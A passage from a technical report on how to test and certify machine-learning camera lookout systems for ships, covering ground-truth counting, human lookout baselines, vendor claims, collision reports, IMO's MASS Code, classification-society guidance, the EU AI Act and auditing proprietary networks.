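Testers should also run deliberately chosen cases, such as ones based on documented collisions or on weaknesses the system has already shown. These cases find faults faster than random ones, but they don't establish a limit on the error rate. The paper is a discussion and includes no experiment on how well testers do any of this. It also points out that testers take on some of the responsibility that navigators used to have.

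### Counting the boats that nobody noticed

Testers at sea have to compile the ground truth, a list of the boats that were really there, because no file contains every boat's position. Radar, AIS and the crew may all miss the same boat, which would leave it off the list.

On 8 August 2022, the US Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser struck the small open boat Desakata north of Puerto Rico. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) identified poor lookout on both vessels and the difficulty of detecting small boats by radar as safety issues. The cutter's bridge crew did not know they had hit anything until a crew member saw wreckage floating down the side, according to PortNews' *NTSB encourages use of radar reflectors to avoid collisions*. If the cutter had passed 50 metres to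 one side, no log would have mentioned the boat, and a trial would not have counted it as a miss.

Testers can borrow a method that biologists use to estimate how many animals they missed. Suppose that on one stretch of sea the radar picks up 80 boats, and a person reviewing video from a separate zoom camera finds 70, of which 56 are also on the radar list. The reviewer found 56 of the radar's 80 boats, or 70%. If the reviewer also found 70% of all the boats, there were 100. The two lists together contain 94, so about six boats are missing from both.

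If the perception system reported 85 of the 94 boats on the combined list, its recall against that list is 90%. If it also missed the six boats that the list omits, its recall over all 100 boats is 85%.

The estimate assumes that boats the radar misses are no harder for the reviewer to find than any others, but a low grey hull in haze is hard for both to detect. If there were another 20 boats that neither could detect, the calculation would still give 100 boats instead of 120, so the six is better read as a minimum.

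To do better, the tester needs a source that doesn't depend on what anyone can detect from the ship. Lending GPS loggers to a fishing fleet for a season would give the position of every participating boat in any weather. Some skippers will refuse, perhaps including those who switch off AIS to hide their fishing grounds. A drone flying ahead of the ship can photograph boats from above, where the hull stands out against the water. But it can't fly in every wind, and its camera also loses range in haze. On a short ferry route, cameras and radar on shore may cover part of the crossing.

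The ground truth also has to extend beyond the required detection range. A reviewer who can spot boats only within two miles can't tell what the system should have reported at three, unless they play the video backwards, as annotators can, and follow each boat out from close range. As with AIS labels, an alert that matches nothing in the ground truth may be a real boat.

### The human lookout as a baseline

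Shipping has long judged new designs by whether they are at least as safe as conventional ones. This suggests comparing a perception system with a human lookout. Vasanthan and colleagues note that human behaviour is hard to measure, which makes the baseline hard to establish.

In a rare study for the Danish Maritime Authority, the Technical University of Denmark and the research company FORCE Technology compared a neural network with human navigators. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Outlook*, had navigators on Danish ferries wear eye-tracking glasses and counted an object as observed when the navigator's eyes stayed on it for at least a tenth of a second. Cameras on the ferry filmed the same sea, and the researchers later ran the network on the images. On average, the network first classified an object 24 seconds before the navigator first looked at it. The lead was 30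 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys.

A ship travelling at 18 knots covers about 220 metres in 24 seconds. The differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they follow the normal curve that the researchers drew over them, the navigator looked first at about 28% of the objects.

The 24-second difference also doesn't account for misses, because the researchers could calculate it only for objects that the navigator looked at and the network detected. In a separate check on labelled images, the network found every nearby buoy and ship, but only about a third of the distant buoys and two-thirds of the distant ships. The researchers separated near from far by eye. The glasses worked only in daylight and could not show which objects the navigators picked out on the radar screen. A navigator may have known about a ship from radar and seen no need to look at it yet.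 People can also look at a boat without noticing it.

Accident reports are the other source of evidence about human lookouts. The bridge team of the ship Yangze 7 did not detect the towboat Miss Peggy until it was less than a ship's length ahead, according to NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision*. Bensalhia (2025), in *Human watchkeepers under microscope*, reports that neither the cargo ship Solong nor the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate had a dedicated lookout before their collision in March 2025. Such cases show how lookouts fail but not how often, because nobody counts the encounters that went well.

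Even a careful study would have to choose which human to use as the baseline. Blanke and colleagues write that the maritime world accepts no single correct way to keep a lookout and allows navigators to differ within a margin. The baseline would also be stricter if the officer kept the radar alarms switched on. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has found that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* (2025).

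Kalevi Tervo of ABB told MarineLink that humans and automation differ so much that the demand for "equivalent or better" performance loses its meaning, at least for a single function. A human lookout takes initiative, passes on information that nobody asked for, and steps in when the officer is busy. A detector that spots boats better than the lookout replaces only part of the lookout's work.

He is right that one comparison can't settle whether the bridge is safe. But if testers measure the officer and the system on the same encounters, they can answer a more useful question, which is how often both miss the same boat. Here is an invented result from 1,000 encounters in a silent trial with good ground truth:

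| | System reports the boat in time | System misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notices it in time | 900 | 30 |
| Officer misses it | 50 | 20 |

Of 1,000 boats, the system misses 50 and the officer misses 70, so the system is "better than human". Replacing the officer with the system would lower the miss rate from 7% to 5%, but 30 boats that the officer noticed would be missed. Keeping the officer and adding the system would lower the miss rate to 2%, provided the officer acts on every alert.

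The earlier risk calculation assumed that an alert officer overlooks one in ten of the boats that the system misses. In the table, the officer overlooks 20 of the 50 boats that the system missed, or 40%. If the officer's misses had been independent of the system's, only three or four boats would have escaped both. At 40%, the tolerable miss rate drops from 1 in 4,000 encounters to 1 in 16,000. Measuring the overlap between their misses requires recording when the officer notices a boat. A button is simple, but officers who have to press it will probably look harder than usual.

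### What assessors and vendors have published

Lloyd's Register assessed Orca AI's camera system on a feeder container ship that sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro, Italy, to Marsaxlokk, Malta, via Bar, Montenegro. The route included the Strait of Messina, busy port approaches, an anchorage and open sea. An assessor on board, Han Beng Koe, gave feedback on performance and usability while the team compared the system with "established navigation references". The evaluation used precision, recall and crew feedback, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*.

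In April 2026, Orca AI announced that ClassNK had given its perception system a technology qualification. The Maritime Executive published the company's own announcement as *Orca AI Receives ClassNK Qualification for Autonomous Ship Perception* (2026). The qualification covers the system's role in DFFAS+, a consortium of 51 companies within the Meguri 2040 programme, led by MTI, the technology company of the shipping group NYK. Three camera units give a view all round the ship and send tracked objects directly to the autonomous navigation system.

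MTI's director, Hideyuki Ando, said that the project's flagship, the Genbu, had received ClassNK's notation for automatic navigation, which is an entry in the ship's class record, and that Japan's transport ministry had certified the ship as an autonomous vessel. Both approvals apply to the whole ship, so they don't show how often the cameras miss a boat.

Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) and the classification society Korean Register agreed in January 2026 to develop a common way of testing AI perception and other autonomy software on uncrewed vessels. Marine Link's *DSTA, Korean Register Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Maritime Systems* (2026) and Korean Register's announcement, published in The Maritime Executive as *DSTA and KR to Advance Verification and Validation for Autonomous Systems* (2026), describe the plan but do not yet report test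 results.

| Case | Stated by the assessor | Stated by the vendor or user | Figures missing from these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register and Orca AI | The trial gives "a clear indication of the performance potential" and a framework for evaluating similar systems | Orca AI: detection is earlier and more accurate, and over 1,200 vessels use the system | Precision, recall, number of encounters and misses |
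| ClassNK and Orca AI | Nothing; the announcement does not quote ClassNK | Orca AI: the system meets the performance requirements for autonomous navigation. MTI: it is a validated source of data | The requirements, the ODD, number of encounters, miss rate |
| Genbu | Nothing in the same announcement | MTI: the ship has both approvals | Any result for perception |
| DSTA and Korean Register | They will develop test methods and safety guidelines | No vendor involved | No tests reported |

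The strengths of Lloyd's Register's design are that an independent assessor sailed with the ship and the crew judged whether the system was usable. Computer Weekly does not say what the navigation references were. If they were mainly radar and AIS, the recall leaves out boats that neither showed, even though Orca AI says its system is meant for targets that traditional equipment can miss.

One voyage also can't establish a low miss rate. Showing a rate below 1 in 4,000 takes 11,982 encounters without a miss, and on this voyage that would have meant meeting more than 14 separate craft per mile. A trial of this length can find common faults and show whether officers can work with the display.

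The ClassNK qualification may rest on much stronger evidence than the announcement gives. Orca AI's chief technology officer, Dor Raviv, mentions extensive work with ClassNK on accuracy, sensor fusion and benchmarking. An owner who wants to rely on the qualification should ask for the conditions it covers, the number of encounters behind it and a list of what the system missed.

### Accident reports

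No accident investigator appears to have published a report attributing a collision to an error by a learned perception system. The closest published cases involve small uncrewed vessels.

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat ran into an uncrewed research vessel owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on Lake Erie. The research vessel was 4.8 metres long, with only about 30 centimetres of her hull above the water. She was holding position automatically while a remote pilot monitored her from shore. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the NTSB found the monitoring passive and insufficient, which in effect left the vessel without a proper lookout. She could not assess and avoid traffic by herself, so the collision did not involve a detector failure.

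In September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided with the uncrewed survey vessel X18 in a wind farm off the English coast, and X18 sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies and a low sun. It says investigators considered whether each vessel could see the other, but it does not specify what detection equipment X18 carried. The final report has not yet been published. The confidential reporting programme CHIRP describes a similar collision, possibly the same one, in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. The transfer vessel's crew were reportedly steaming into the sun's reflection and did not see the low uncrewed vessel ahead.

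Both collisions give testers a new kind of target to add to their scenarios. Seen from the side at one kilometre, the Lake Erie vessel's hull would be about eight pixels long but only half a pixel high in the 1,920-pixel camera's image. The NTSB recommended that the research vessel's operator test how well other mariners can detect its uncrewed vessels, using the kinds of traffic those vessels are likely to meet.

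The lack of accident reports is weak evidence that learned perception is safe. If all 1,200 vessels that Orca AI counts had used the system for a year without such a collision, the rate would be below about one in 400 ship-years, with 95% confidence. The earlier example allowed perception to cause only one such collision in 2,000 ship-years. Nearly all those ships presumably had an officer on watch who could catch the system's misses, and some collisions with small craft are never investigated. When a collision is investigated, the investigator can tell whether the network failed to detect the boat only if the ship kept the video and the network's output. The Winslow Griesser had no voyage data recorder, and the NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard fit recorders or equivalent equipment across its cutter fleet.

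## What the current rules ask for

A flag administration decides whether a ship may rely on a perception system, so it needs a standard to compare the test results with. Since 1 July 2026 the main international text has been IMO's MASS Code. Classification societies publish more detailed guidance on neural networks, and European Union law covers some equipment on ships that fly European flags.

### A voluntary code, mandatory from 2032 at the earliest

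IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). A flag administration can apply, adapt or disregard it, and paragraph 6.1.4 allows a different approval process. IMO (2026) plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. A new chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, would make it mandatory.

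These dates may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target. One state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so a ship approved by its flag administration may not be allowed into every port.

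Before the mandatory version, IMO plans an experience-building phase in which governments and companies report how the Code works in practice. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework and left the discussion to the next session, MSC 112. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so there is no decision as of 5 December. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry group One Sea has proposed standardised data collection. The draft tasks for MSC 112 include a reporting template with defined data fields and a data repository.

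Those data fields will largely determine whether the mandatory Code can contain measured figures for perception. If they include encounters, misses and weather, IMO could start to compare systems. Even then, two years of reports from ten ships like the one in the earlier example, with no misses, would only show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,300.

### Most advisory cameras probably fall outside it

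The Code applies to cargo ships that come under SOLAS, which generally means 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes passenger ships, including ferries such as Bastø 6 and Olympia Dream Seto. It also excludes government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered the research vessel in the Lake Erie collision.

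It is harder to tell whether the Code covers a system that only advises the officer. Under paragraph 4.2, a process is autonomous if it determines control actions without human intervention, and paragraph 4.7 counts acquiring and analysing information as control actions. Read literally, these paragraphs cover a network that marks boats on a screen. But paragraph 2.1 limits the Code to ships for which the flag administration considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. A ship whose officer keeps a lookout by sight and hearing already complies with COLREG, so most administrations will probably treat advisory cameras as ordinary bridge equipment. The Code would then exclude nearly all of the 1,200 vessels that Orca AI counts as users.

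But if the officer leaves the bridge in good weather, as ABB's Tervo has suggested could happen, the system keeps the lookout and the Code's provisions on navigation apply to it. A developer who expects customers to move from using the system for advice to leaving the bridge unattended should, from the start, collect evidence that meets the Code's standard.

### The five approval steps

Paragraph 6.1.6 divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. For each step, Annex 1 lists the documents that the submitter, usually the owner or shipyard, must supply. The right-hand column applies them to a perception system.

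| Step | Main documents | What belongs there for perception |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations (a description of the ship, her functions and her limits); first risk assessment | Waters, weather and objects the system has to deal with |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment; division of tasks between people and machines; verification and validation plan | Detection range, tolerable miss rate, false-alarm limit, and the test for each |
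| Testing, simulation and other methods | Test reports | Results from recordings, simulation and sea trials |
| Final approval | Justification that the ship is equivalent to a conventional one; proposed surveys | Results compared with the agreed limits; remaining restrictions |
| Operation | Updated documents if the approved concept changes | Logged misses and false alerts |

The second step matters most for perception. Under annex 1, the design should be clear enough by the end of this step to determine "appropriate performance criteria" that tests can verify. This is the only step where a detection range would naturally be specified, and the submitter has to propose it.

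The verification and validation plan should cover high-risk functions, the limits of operation, responses to faults, and "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". For a camera, that would include salt on the lens, a low sun, and images that arrive half a second late. The plan also has to show that the tests add no new hazards, which affects any test that stages a near-collision with a real boat. Annex 1 recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test, but paragraph 3.5 rules out simulation as a replacement for it, so a submitter cannot gain approval on simulated encounters alone. Annex 1 sets no minimum length for the full-scale test, so one voyage could satisfy it.

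Under paragraph 5.5, the flag administration may issue a provisional certificate before the full-scale test, once the submitter has tested the individual systems. The certificate covers only a stated period and area, and paragraph 6.4.3 calls for extra protection during the trial, such as operating in a different mode from the final one. For perception, this could mean keeping an officer on the bridge during the trial, even if the owner eventually wants to leave it empty.

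A provisional certificate lets a ship collect encounters legally, but in the example with an alert officer, validation required 60 ship-years without a miss. A flag administration that grants final approval after one year is relying mainly on something other than the trial, such as recordings from other ships, and it should know what that is.

### "Expected of a conventional ship"

Paragraph 6.2 sets the standard for the whole approval as the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. The submitter develops detailed criteria from the Code's provisions and a risk assessment, then agrees them with the flag administration.

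For a lookout, that comparison needs a human miss rate, which neither the Danish eye-tracking study nor accident reports provide. If one submitter assumes that a conventional lookout misses one small craft in 50 and another assumes one in 500, a network that misses one in 200 is better than the lookout in the first application and worse in the second. Both submitters could defend their assumptions, and the administration has little evidence to correct either.

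The Code is more useful on failures that coincide. Paragraph 7.9 requires the risk assessment to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection. Haze is one such event because it affects both the camera and the officer. A remote operator ashore is a weaker second layer than the officer if the operator sees only the camera's picture, because an object two pixels wide that is too faint for the network will often be too faint for a person looking at a compressed copy of the same image. An assessor can use paragraph 7.9 to reject a calculation that multiplies the network's and the human's miss rates as if they were independent.

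### Knowing when the system has left its ODD

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. Chapter 13 adds an alert for when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to. Paragraph 8.7.4 requires that people have ample time to understand the situation and take control.

Some limits are easy to monitor. A visibility sensor measures haze around the ship, and motion sensors give a rough idea of the sea state, but neither will detect a fog bank two miles ahead. The system can also check itself against passing traffic. If AIS and radar show a merchant ship four miles away and the camera does not report it, the lens may be dirty or the air hazier than the sensor indicates. But a camera that passes this check with a 200-metre ship may still be unable to detect a six-metre boat, so the check reveals only gross failures.

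An unfamiliar hull is a harder problem. If the ODD consists of weather, sea state and area, a network can operate within it and still miss the same grey wooden boat every time the boat passes. Adding "vessels similar to those in the training data" to the ODD would not help much, because the system would have to detect the boat before it could judge whether it was unusual. An onboard monitor therefore cannot cover this case, so the submitter has to cover it with evidence about many different vessels.

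### Thirty days of logs, and software that people can audit

Paragraph 9.10 requires systems to keep their logs for at least 30 days and to record enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. The flag administration and accident investigators can ask for the logs.

The paragraph does not mention camera images, although an investigator needs them to find out whether the network missed a boat. Thirty days may also be too short. If a fishing boat fails to return and nobody on the ship noticed a collision, police may need weeks to work out which ships passed. The owner has to keep the recordings, or at least the reviewed encounters, far longer to count encounters over a whole trial.

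Chapter 10 sets out principles for software. Under paragraph 10.4, relevant personnel should understand the technology, with the help of "auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". Data sources are the most informative of these to audit, because an auditor can learn little from a neural network's weights. An auditor can find out how many training images show wooden boats at dusk, who labelled them, and whether the test voyages were separate from the training data. Paragraph 10.4 therefore gives an assessor grounds to request the data records described earlier, although a vendor may reply that they are secret.

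Paragraph 10.8 is a single sentence stating that software should be designed and developed to prevent unintended bias. At sea, the most dangerous bias is against small craft. The paragraph gives no way to measure this bias, but reporting recall separately for vessels with and without AIS would be a reasonable start.

The Code does not mention neural networks or machine learning in its first sixteen chapters. The software standards in its footnotes cover topics such as functional safety, software quality and integrated navigation. Bureau Veritas, by contrast, lists international standards on data quality for machine learning and on the robustness of neural networks. A submitter could meet every standard in the Code's footnotes without testing for leakage between training and test images.

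### Chapter 16 contains no detection range

Perception appears in chapter 16 of the Code, on the safety of navigation. Under paragraph 16.4.2, a navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness". The Code gives three expected performances for this. The system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, continuously analyse the situation and predict how it will develop, and make the information and analysis accessible.

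Chapter 16 sets no detection range, miss rate or false-alarm rate, and it names no target, whereas IMO's radar standard specifies a ten-metre boat at 3.4 miles. The nearest thing to a false-alarm limit is the provision in chapter 13 that alert management should be able to minimise the number of alerts. IMO's guidance on the concept of operations includes an example traffic limit of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and the submitter fills in the X. A detector that finds 95% of small boats at three miles and one that finds 50% both satisfy the words "continuously monitor" in 16.4.2, so only the criteria agreed under paragraph 6.2 can distinguish them.

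This was deliberate. According to the IMO committee report, parts I and II of the Code are prescriptive, while part III, which includes chapter 16, is goal-based, meaning it states what a ship must achieve and leaves the method open. The main argument for the goal-based approach is that the technology changes quickly. Delegations warned against regulatory barriers in areas where experience is still developing, and DNV describes its own rules for autonomous ships as "deliberately flexible".

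Detection-range calculations partly support the current rules. With the same turn and margins as the 18-knot ship in the three-mile example, a coaster at 10 knots needs a detection range of about 2.5 miles, and a faster or less manoeuvrable ship needs more. One figure for all ships would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, argue against leaving the criteria to be agreed for each ship. They write that early projects had to rely on case-by-case qualification and broad risk-based guidelines, which led to inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations and considerable extra engineering work. DNV sells the more detailed framework they propose, but the problem they describe follows from the Code's structure. Two flag administrations can agree on different miss rates for the same camera on sister ships, and an owner may choose the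 more lenient administration. The committee also heard that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships, and their administrations would find it hardest to agree criteria with the submitter.

The MASS Record attached to the certificate has spaces for weather limits, fallback states and deviations from other rules, but none for a detection range or miss rate. A port inspector can learn from it that a ship may sail in two-mile visibility, but not how often its perception system fails to detect a boat in those conditions.

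The objection to a universal number therefore seems right, but it does not justify leaving out the unit. IMO could require every submitter to calculate the distance from the ship's speed and turn, and to count misses per encounter. Radar changed a great deal between 1971 and 2004, but IMO kept its table and raised the numbers.

### Bureau Veritas: 18 documents and a sample ODD

The most specific of the classification-society documents covered here is NI692, the guidance note on machine learning that Bureau Veritas published in October 2025. It lists 18 documents that a submitter should supply:

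| Subject | Documents |
|---|---|
| Operation | Operational context, functional analysis, human oversight and automation, roles and responsibilities |
| Risk | Risk assessment, mitigation layers, bias assessment, impact assessment, reassessment |
| Data | Collection, preprocessing |
| Model | Design, evaluation |
| System development | Validation, technical environment, implementation |
| Use | Monitoring, maintenance |

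The functional analysis is a good place for an assessor to begin. The sample analysis breaks a collision warning down into recording an image, preprocessing it and detecting a target, and marks which steps rely on machine learning. A full analysis for a ship would also include the tracker and the alert logic, where the system can still lose a boat it has correctly detected.

Bureau Veritas fills in its forms with examples, and the sample ODD, though plausible, contradicts the requirement. It requires visibility greater than two nautical miles, data from at least 90% of sensor coverage, no extreme weather within 200 miles, and a live connection to shore. If visibility is two miles, the camera cannot detect a boat at three. The ship in the earlier example would then have to slow from 18 to 15 knots to pass even half a mile clear, and to 3 knots to pass 0.9 miles clear. The sample ODD has no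 limits on speed, wave height or light, although the sample operational envelope allows both day and night. Bureau Veritas offers these examples as illustrations and does not impose them as limits, but a submitter who copies the sample ODD will repeat its contradiction and omissions.

The sample pass marks need the same care:

| Measure | Pass mark | Sample result | Difficulty for a ship's lookout |
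|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | 0.905 on test data | A detector that reports nothing can pass if most images show empty sea |
| Mean overlap of rectangles | At least 0.75 | 0.77 | A one-pixel offset on a six-pixel boat gives 0.38 |
| Accuracy on altered images | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 | The average passes and the worst case fails |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 | The average passes and the worst case fails |

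The sample does not include the number of images the tester used. The tester would need about 9,300 independent images to show with 95% confidence that a network scoring 0.905 has a true score above 0.90. The last two rows again concern the choice between average and worst-case risk, which the submitter has to make before the test.

Under paragraph 6.3.11, Bureau Veritas can question or reject the submitter's criteria, and it gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example that it might find insufficient. For monitoring in service, its sample log uses an error rate of no more than 0.08 and a confidence of at least 80%. Confidence is easy to log, but a missed boat has no confidence score, so the average can stay high while the network misses boats. A system at sea can calculate its error rate only if another source establishes which boats were there.

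Two other provisions leave room for weak evidence. The note recommends that training data share no "instances" with the other datasets, to prevent leakage. A random split of video frames meets this wording because no image appears twice, but it still allows the leakage described earlier. The note also excludes the integration of machine learning into larger systems, so an approval under it would cover the network and leave its connection to the tracker, radar and steering for another assessment.

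Under NI692, the "deployer", the company that operates the system, should validate it on real operating data. Shipowners rarely employ people who can do this, so many will ask the vendor to do it. The assessor should then record that the vendor tested its own product.

### DNV, ClassNK and what is binding

DNV launched its notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships (AROS) in December 2024 and has offered them since 1 January 2025, according to Offshore Energy's *DNV*. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* defines each notation by its function (navigation, engineering, operations or safety), its mode and where people control the ship from. The modes run from remote control and decision support to supervised and full autonomy.

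The notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) means that the navigation system supports the officer's decisions on parts of the voyage, sails the ship under supervision on others, and accepts control from on board or from shore. This suits a perception system that switches between advising and steering. An assessor should expect separate evidence for each code, because the tolerable miss rate changes with the mode.

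The notations are based on a guideline, DNV-CG-0264, which DNV first published in 2018. It starts from an IMO circular on approving alternative designs, which the MASS Code also uses. DNV applies it in agreement with flag administrations and acts as the third-party verifier. For the network itself, DNV has a separate recommended practice on assuring machine-learning applications, DNV-RP-0665, which is not specific to ships.

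ClassNK has published guidelines for automated and autonomous operation since 2020. It assigns notations to ships, such as the Genbu, and separately qualifies products, such as Orca AI's cameras.

The legal force of these documents differs:

| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| COLREG, including Rule 5 on lookout | Every vessel on the high seas and connected waters |
| IMO's radar performance standards | Makers and owners of the radar that SOLAS requires |
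| IMO's MASS Code | Ships whose flag administration applies it |
| DNV's AROS notations | Owners who request one, for as long as they want to keep it |
| Bureau Veritas' NI692, DNV-RP-0665 | Companies that agree to it, for example in a contract |

An owner can therefore install an advisory camera without meeting any of the requirements in the last three rows. The simplest way to change that is to make payment under the purchase contract conditional on receiving NI692's 18 documents.

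### Where the EU AI Act meets the Marine Equipment Directive

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system that is a safety component of a product is high-risk if the product comes under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act and an independent body has to assess it. The duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of the annex, but not to those in Section B, which covers mainly transport and includes the Marine Equipment Directive. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 110* reprints the recital that names the Directive.

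The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and three more articles apply conditionally. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains the new start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products, which concerns Section A. A ship's camera falls under Section B, so a vendor who promises that it will comply with the Act's high-risk duties "by August 2028" is relying on the wrong section.

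The Act affects marine equipment indirectly, through a paragraph added to the Directive and reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 105*. When the Commission works on standards for marine equipment or adopts technical specifications, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account for AI safety components. This duty applies to the Commission, so a developer will notice it only once a new standard exists.

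The Directive applies to equipment that international conventions require flag administrations to approve, such as radar. An independent body tests the equipment against IMO and other international standards, and the manufacturer then applies a wheel-shaped mark. If a manufacturer builds a neural network into an approved radar to distinguish small boats from waves, and the network is a safety component, it is high-risk and the Directive's radar tests apply to the product.

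A separate camera with a neural network is most likely not on the Directive's list, because SOLAS does not require ships to carry one and IMO has no performance standard for it. It would then need no independent assessment under the Directive and would not become high-risk by that route. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses covers fields such as employment and education, and does not include keeping a lookout at sea. In the sample forms in NI692, Bureau Veritas marks an autonomous navigation system as "high risk" under the Act. An owner should ask which product law that label is based on, because the label currently brings few direct duties for marine equipment.

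The EU is moving further towards sector-specific rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU also moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping requirements. For ships, this leaves it mostly to IMO to decide what any future rule on learned lookout would contain, and the IMO Code does not yet have one.

### Aviation starts from a failure rate

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024 to systems that work together with a pilot. Like the MASS Code, it starts from a concept of operations and an ODD. It then sets more detailed objectives for the network, including whether the data cover the ODD, whether the test data are independent of the training data, and how well performance will hold up on new inputs. Aviation rules also set numerical limits on failure rates, based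 on how severe the consequences would be. On a large aeroplane, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing can't show that directly, because it would take some 3 billion hours without a failure, so engineers combine independent systems and evidence about how they developed each one. Shipping would face the same difficulty even with much looser targets. Unlike an aircraft designer, a ship designer also has to negotiate the target with the flag administration.

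## Checking a proprietary network

After the flag administration has agreed on a miss rate, someone must check that the network meets it, but the developer may refuse to share the weights, training data or code. Stach, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *VerifAI*, surveyed 18 products for autonomous ships, all of which used cameras, and concluded that no existing audit procedure suited these products. They wrote that manufacturers withhold sensitive details for competitive reasons, which leaves the safety of these systems up to the manufacturers.

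An administration can rarely force a developer to publish anything, but it can refuse approval, narrow the operational design domain or demand more test encounters. It can count missed detections without seeing inside the network, but it needs deeper access to find out why the network misses a boat and whether it will miss others that no test included. The shipowner usually submits the application but holds none of the developer's proprietary material, so the purchase contract should give the examiner access to it.

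### Levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the developer claims, and whether the claims agree | Whether they are true | Days of reading | Design choices, data sources |
| Outputs on a sealed test set | How often this version misses boats like those in the set | Why it misses them | Thousands of encounters to record and label | Almost nothing |
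| Scores and uncertainties | How close each miss came to being a detection | Anything about a boat that gets no score | Little beyond the sealed test | Enough, over many pictures, to help someone copy the network |
| Supervised inspection of training data | Whether the data cover the ODD and overlap with the test | How the network behaves | Days on site | Routes, customers, labelling methods |
| Weights in a secure room | Pictures that make the network fail, and shortcuts it relies on | That no other failures exist | Weeks of a specialist's time | The product itself, if anything leaks |
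| Repeating the training | That the declared data and method produce such a network | That the network on board came from them | All the data, the code and a lot of computing | Everything |

Documents are the easiest evidence to get, since the MASS Code calls for auditable data sources and Bureau Veritas has its list of 18 documents. An examiner can look for contradictions between them, such as a brochure advertising detection in all weathers and a data log of 167 encounters, mostly on clear days. But the examiner can't tell from the documents alone whether they describe the software on the ship.

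### The VerifAI procedure

In the full *VerifAI* study, Koch, Stach and colleagues developed an examination at Fraunhofer CML, a German centre for maritime research, in cooperation with BSH. It checks whether a system works, not how it works. This suits manufacturers, who want to keep their technology secret, and the authority, which could not master every network design on the market. The study reflects research up to August 2022 and the researchers' views, not BSH's.

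The worked example is a camera that finds ships and calculates their bearings. The manufacturer splits it into a ship-recognition part and a bearing part, which the examiner can run separately to tell which one missed a ship. For each part, the manufacturer supplies an operational design domain (ODD), a performance metric, a pass mark and a description of the training data. The description has to be detailed enough for the examiner to collect similar data that the manufacturer has not used.

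The examiner then runs each part on those data and also tests it outside its ODD, where it should produce no output. The system needs to raise an alarm when this happens, because an officer in fog may take an empty screen to mean that nothing is nearby.

The outline is sound, but the manufacturer has too much control over the terms. In the example, the network must find 95% of the ships and may report a ship in no more than 5% of the pictures without one. The network in the study's sample result did far better, finding 980 of 984 ships. But it could have missed 49 and still passed, and those could have been all the wooden boats in the set. The camera takes 15 pictures a second, so with no ships in view, a 5% false-report rate would produce 2,700 false reports an hour before the tracker filters them.

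The network also has to find only ships that are "sufficiently identifiable", and the manufacturer describes which ships those are. Unless the agreed detection range determines which ships count, the manufacturer can use that description to exclude the six-metre boat from the test.

The authority collects the test data but shows samples to the manufacturer, which can object that they do not match the description. This catches honest mistakes, such as pictures in the wrong colour format. It also shows the manufacturer what the test will contain and gives it a chance to argue for removing the hard cases. To limit this, the examiner could show only a few pictures, discard them afterwards, and accept objections only about the format and the ODD.

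Koch and colleagues also suggest generating test pictures with an image generator such as DALL-E 2, which guarantees that the developer has never seen them. They assume that real pictures with artificial additions make a better test set than real pictures alone, but the research they cite concerns training. A generated picture of a fleet on the horizon doesn't include the distances to the ships, so it can't be used to measure detection range.

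The study recommends adding the procedure to the EU's Marine Equipment Directive as a separate "module K". The Directive most likely does not list separate cameras, so module K would currently have little to apply to, but a classification society could adopt the procedure now.

### Running a sealed test with a registered fingerprint

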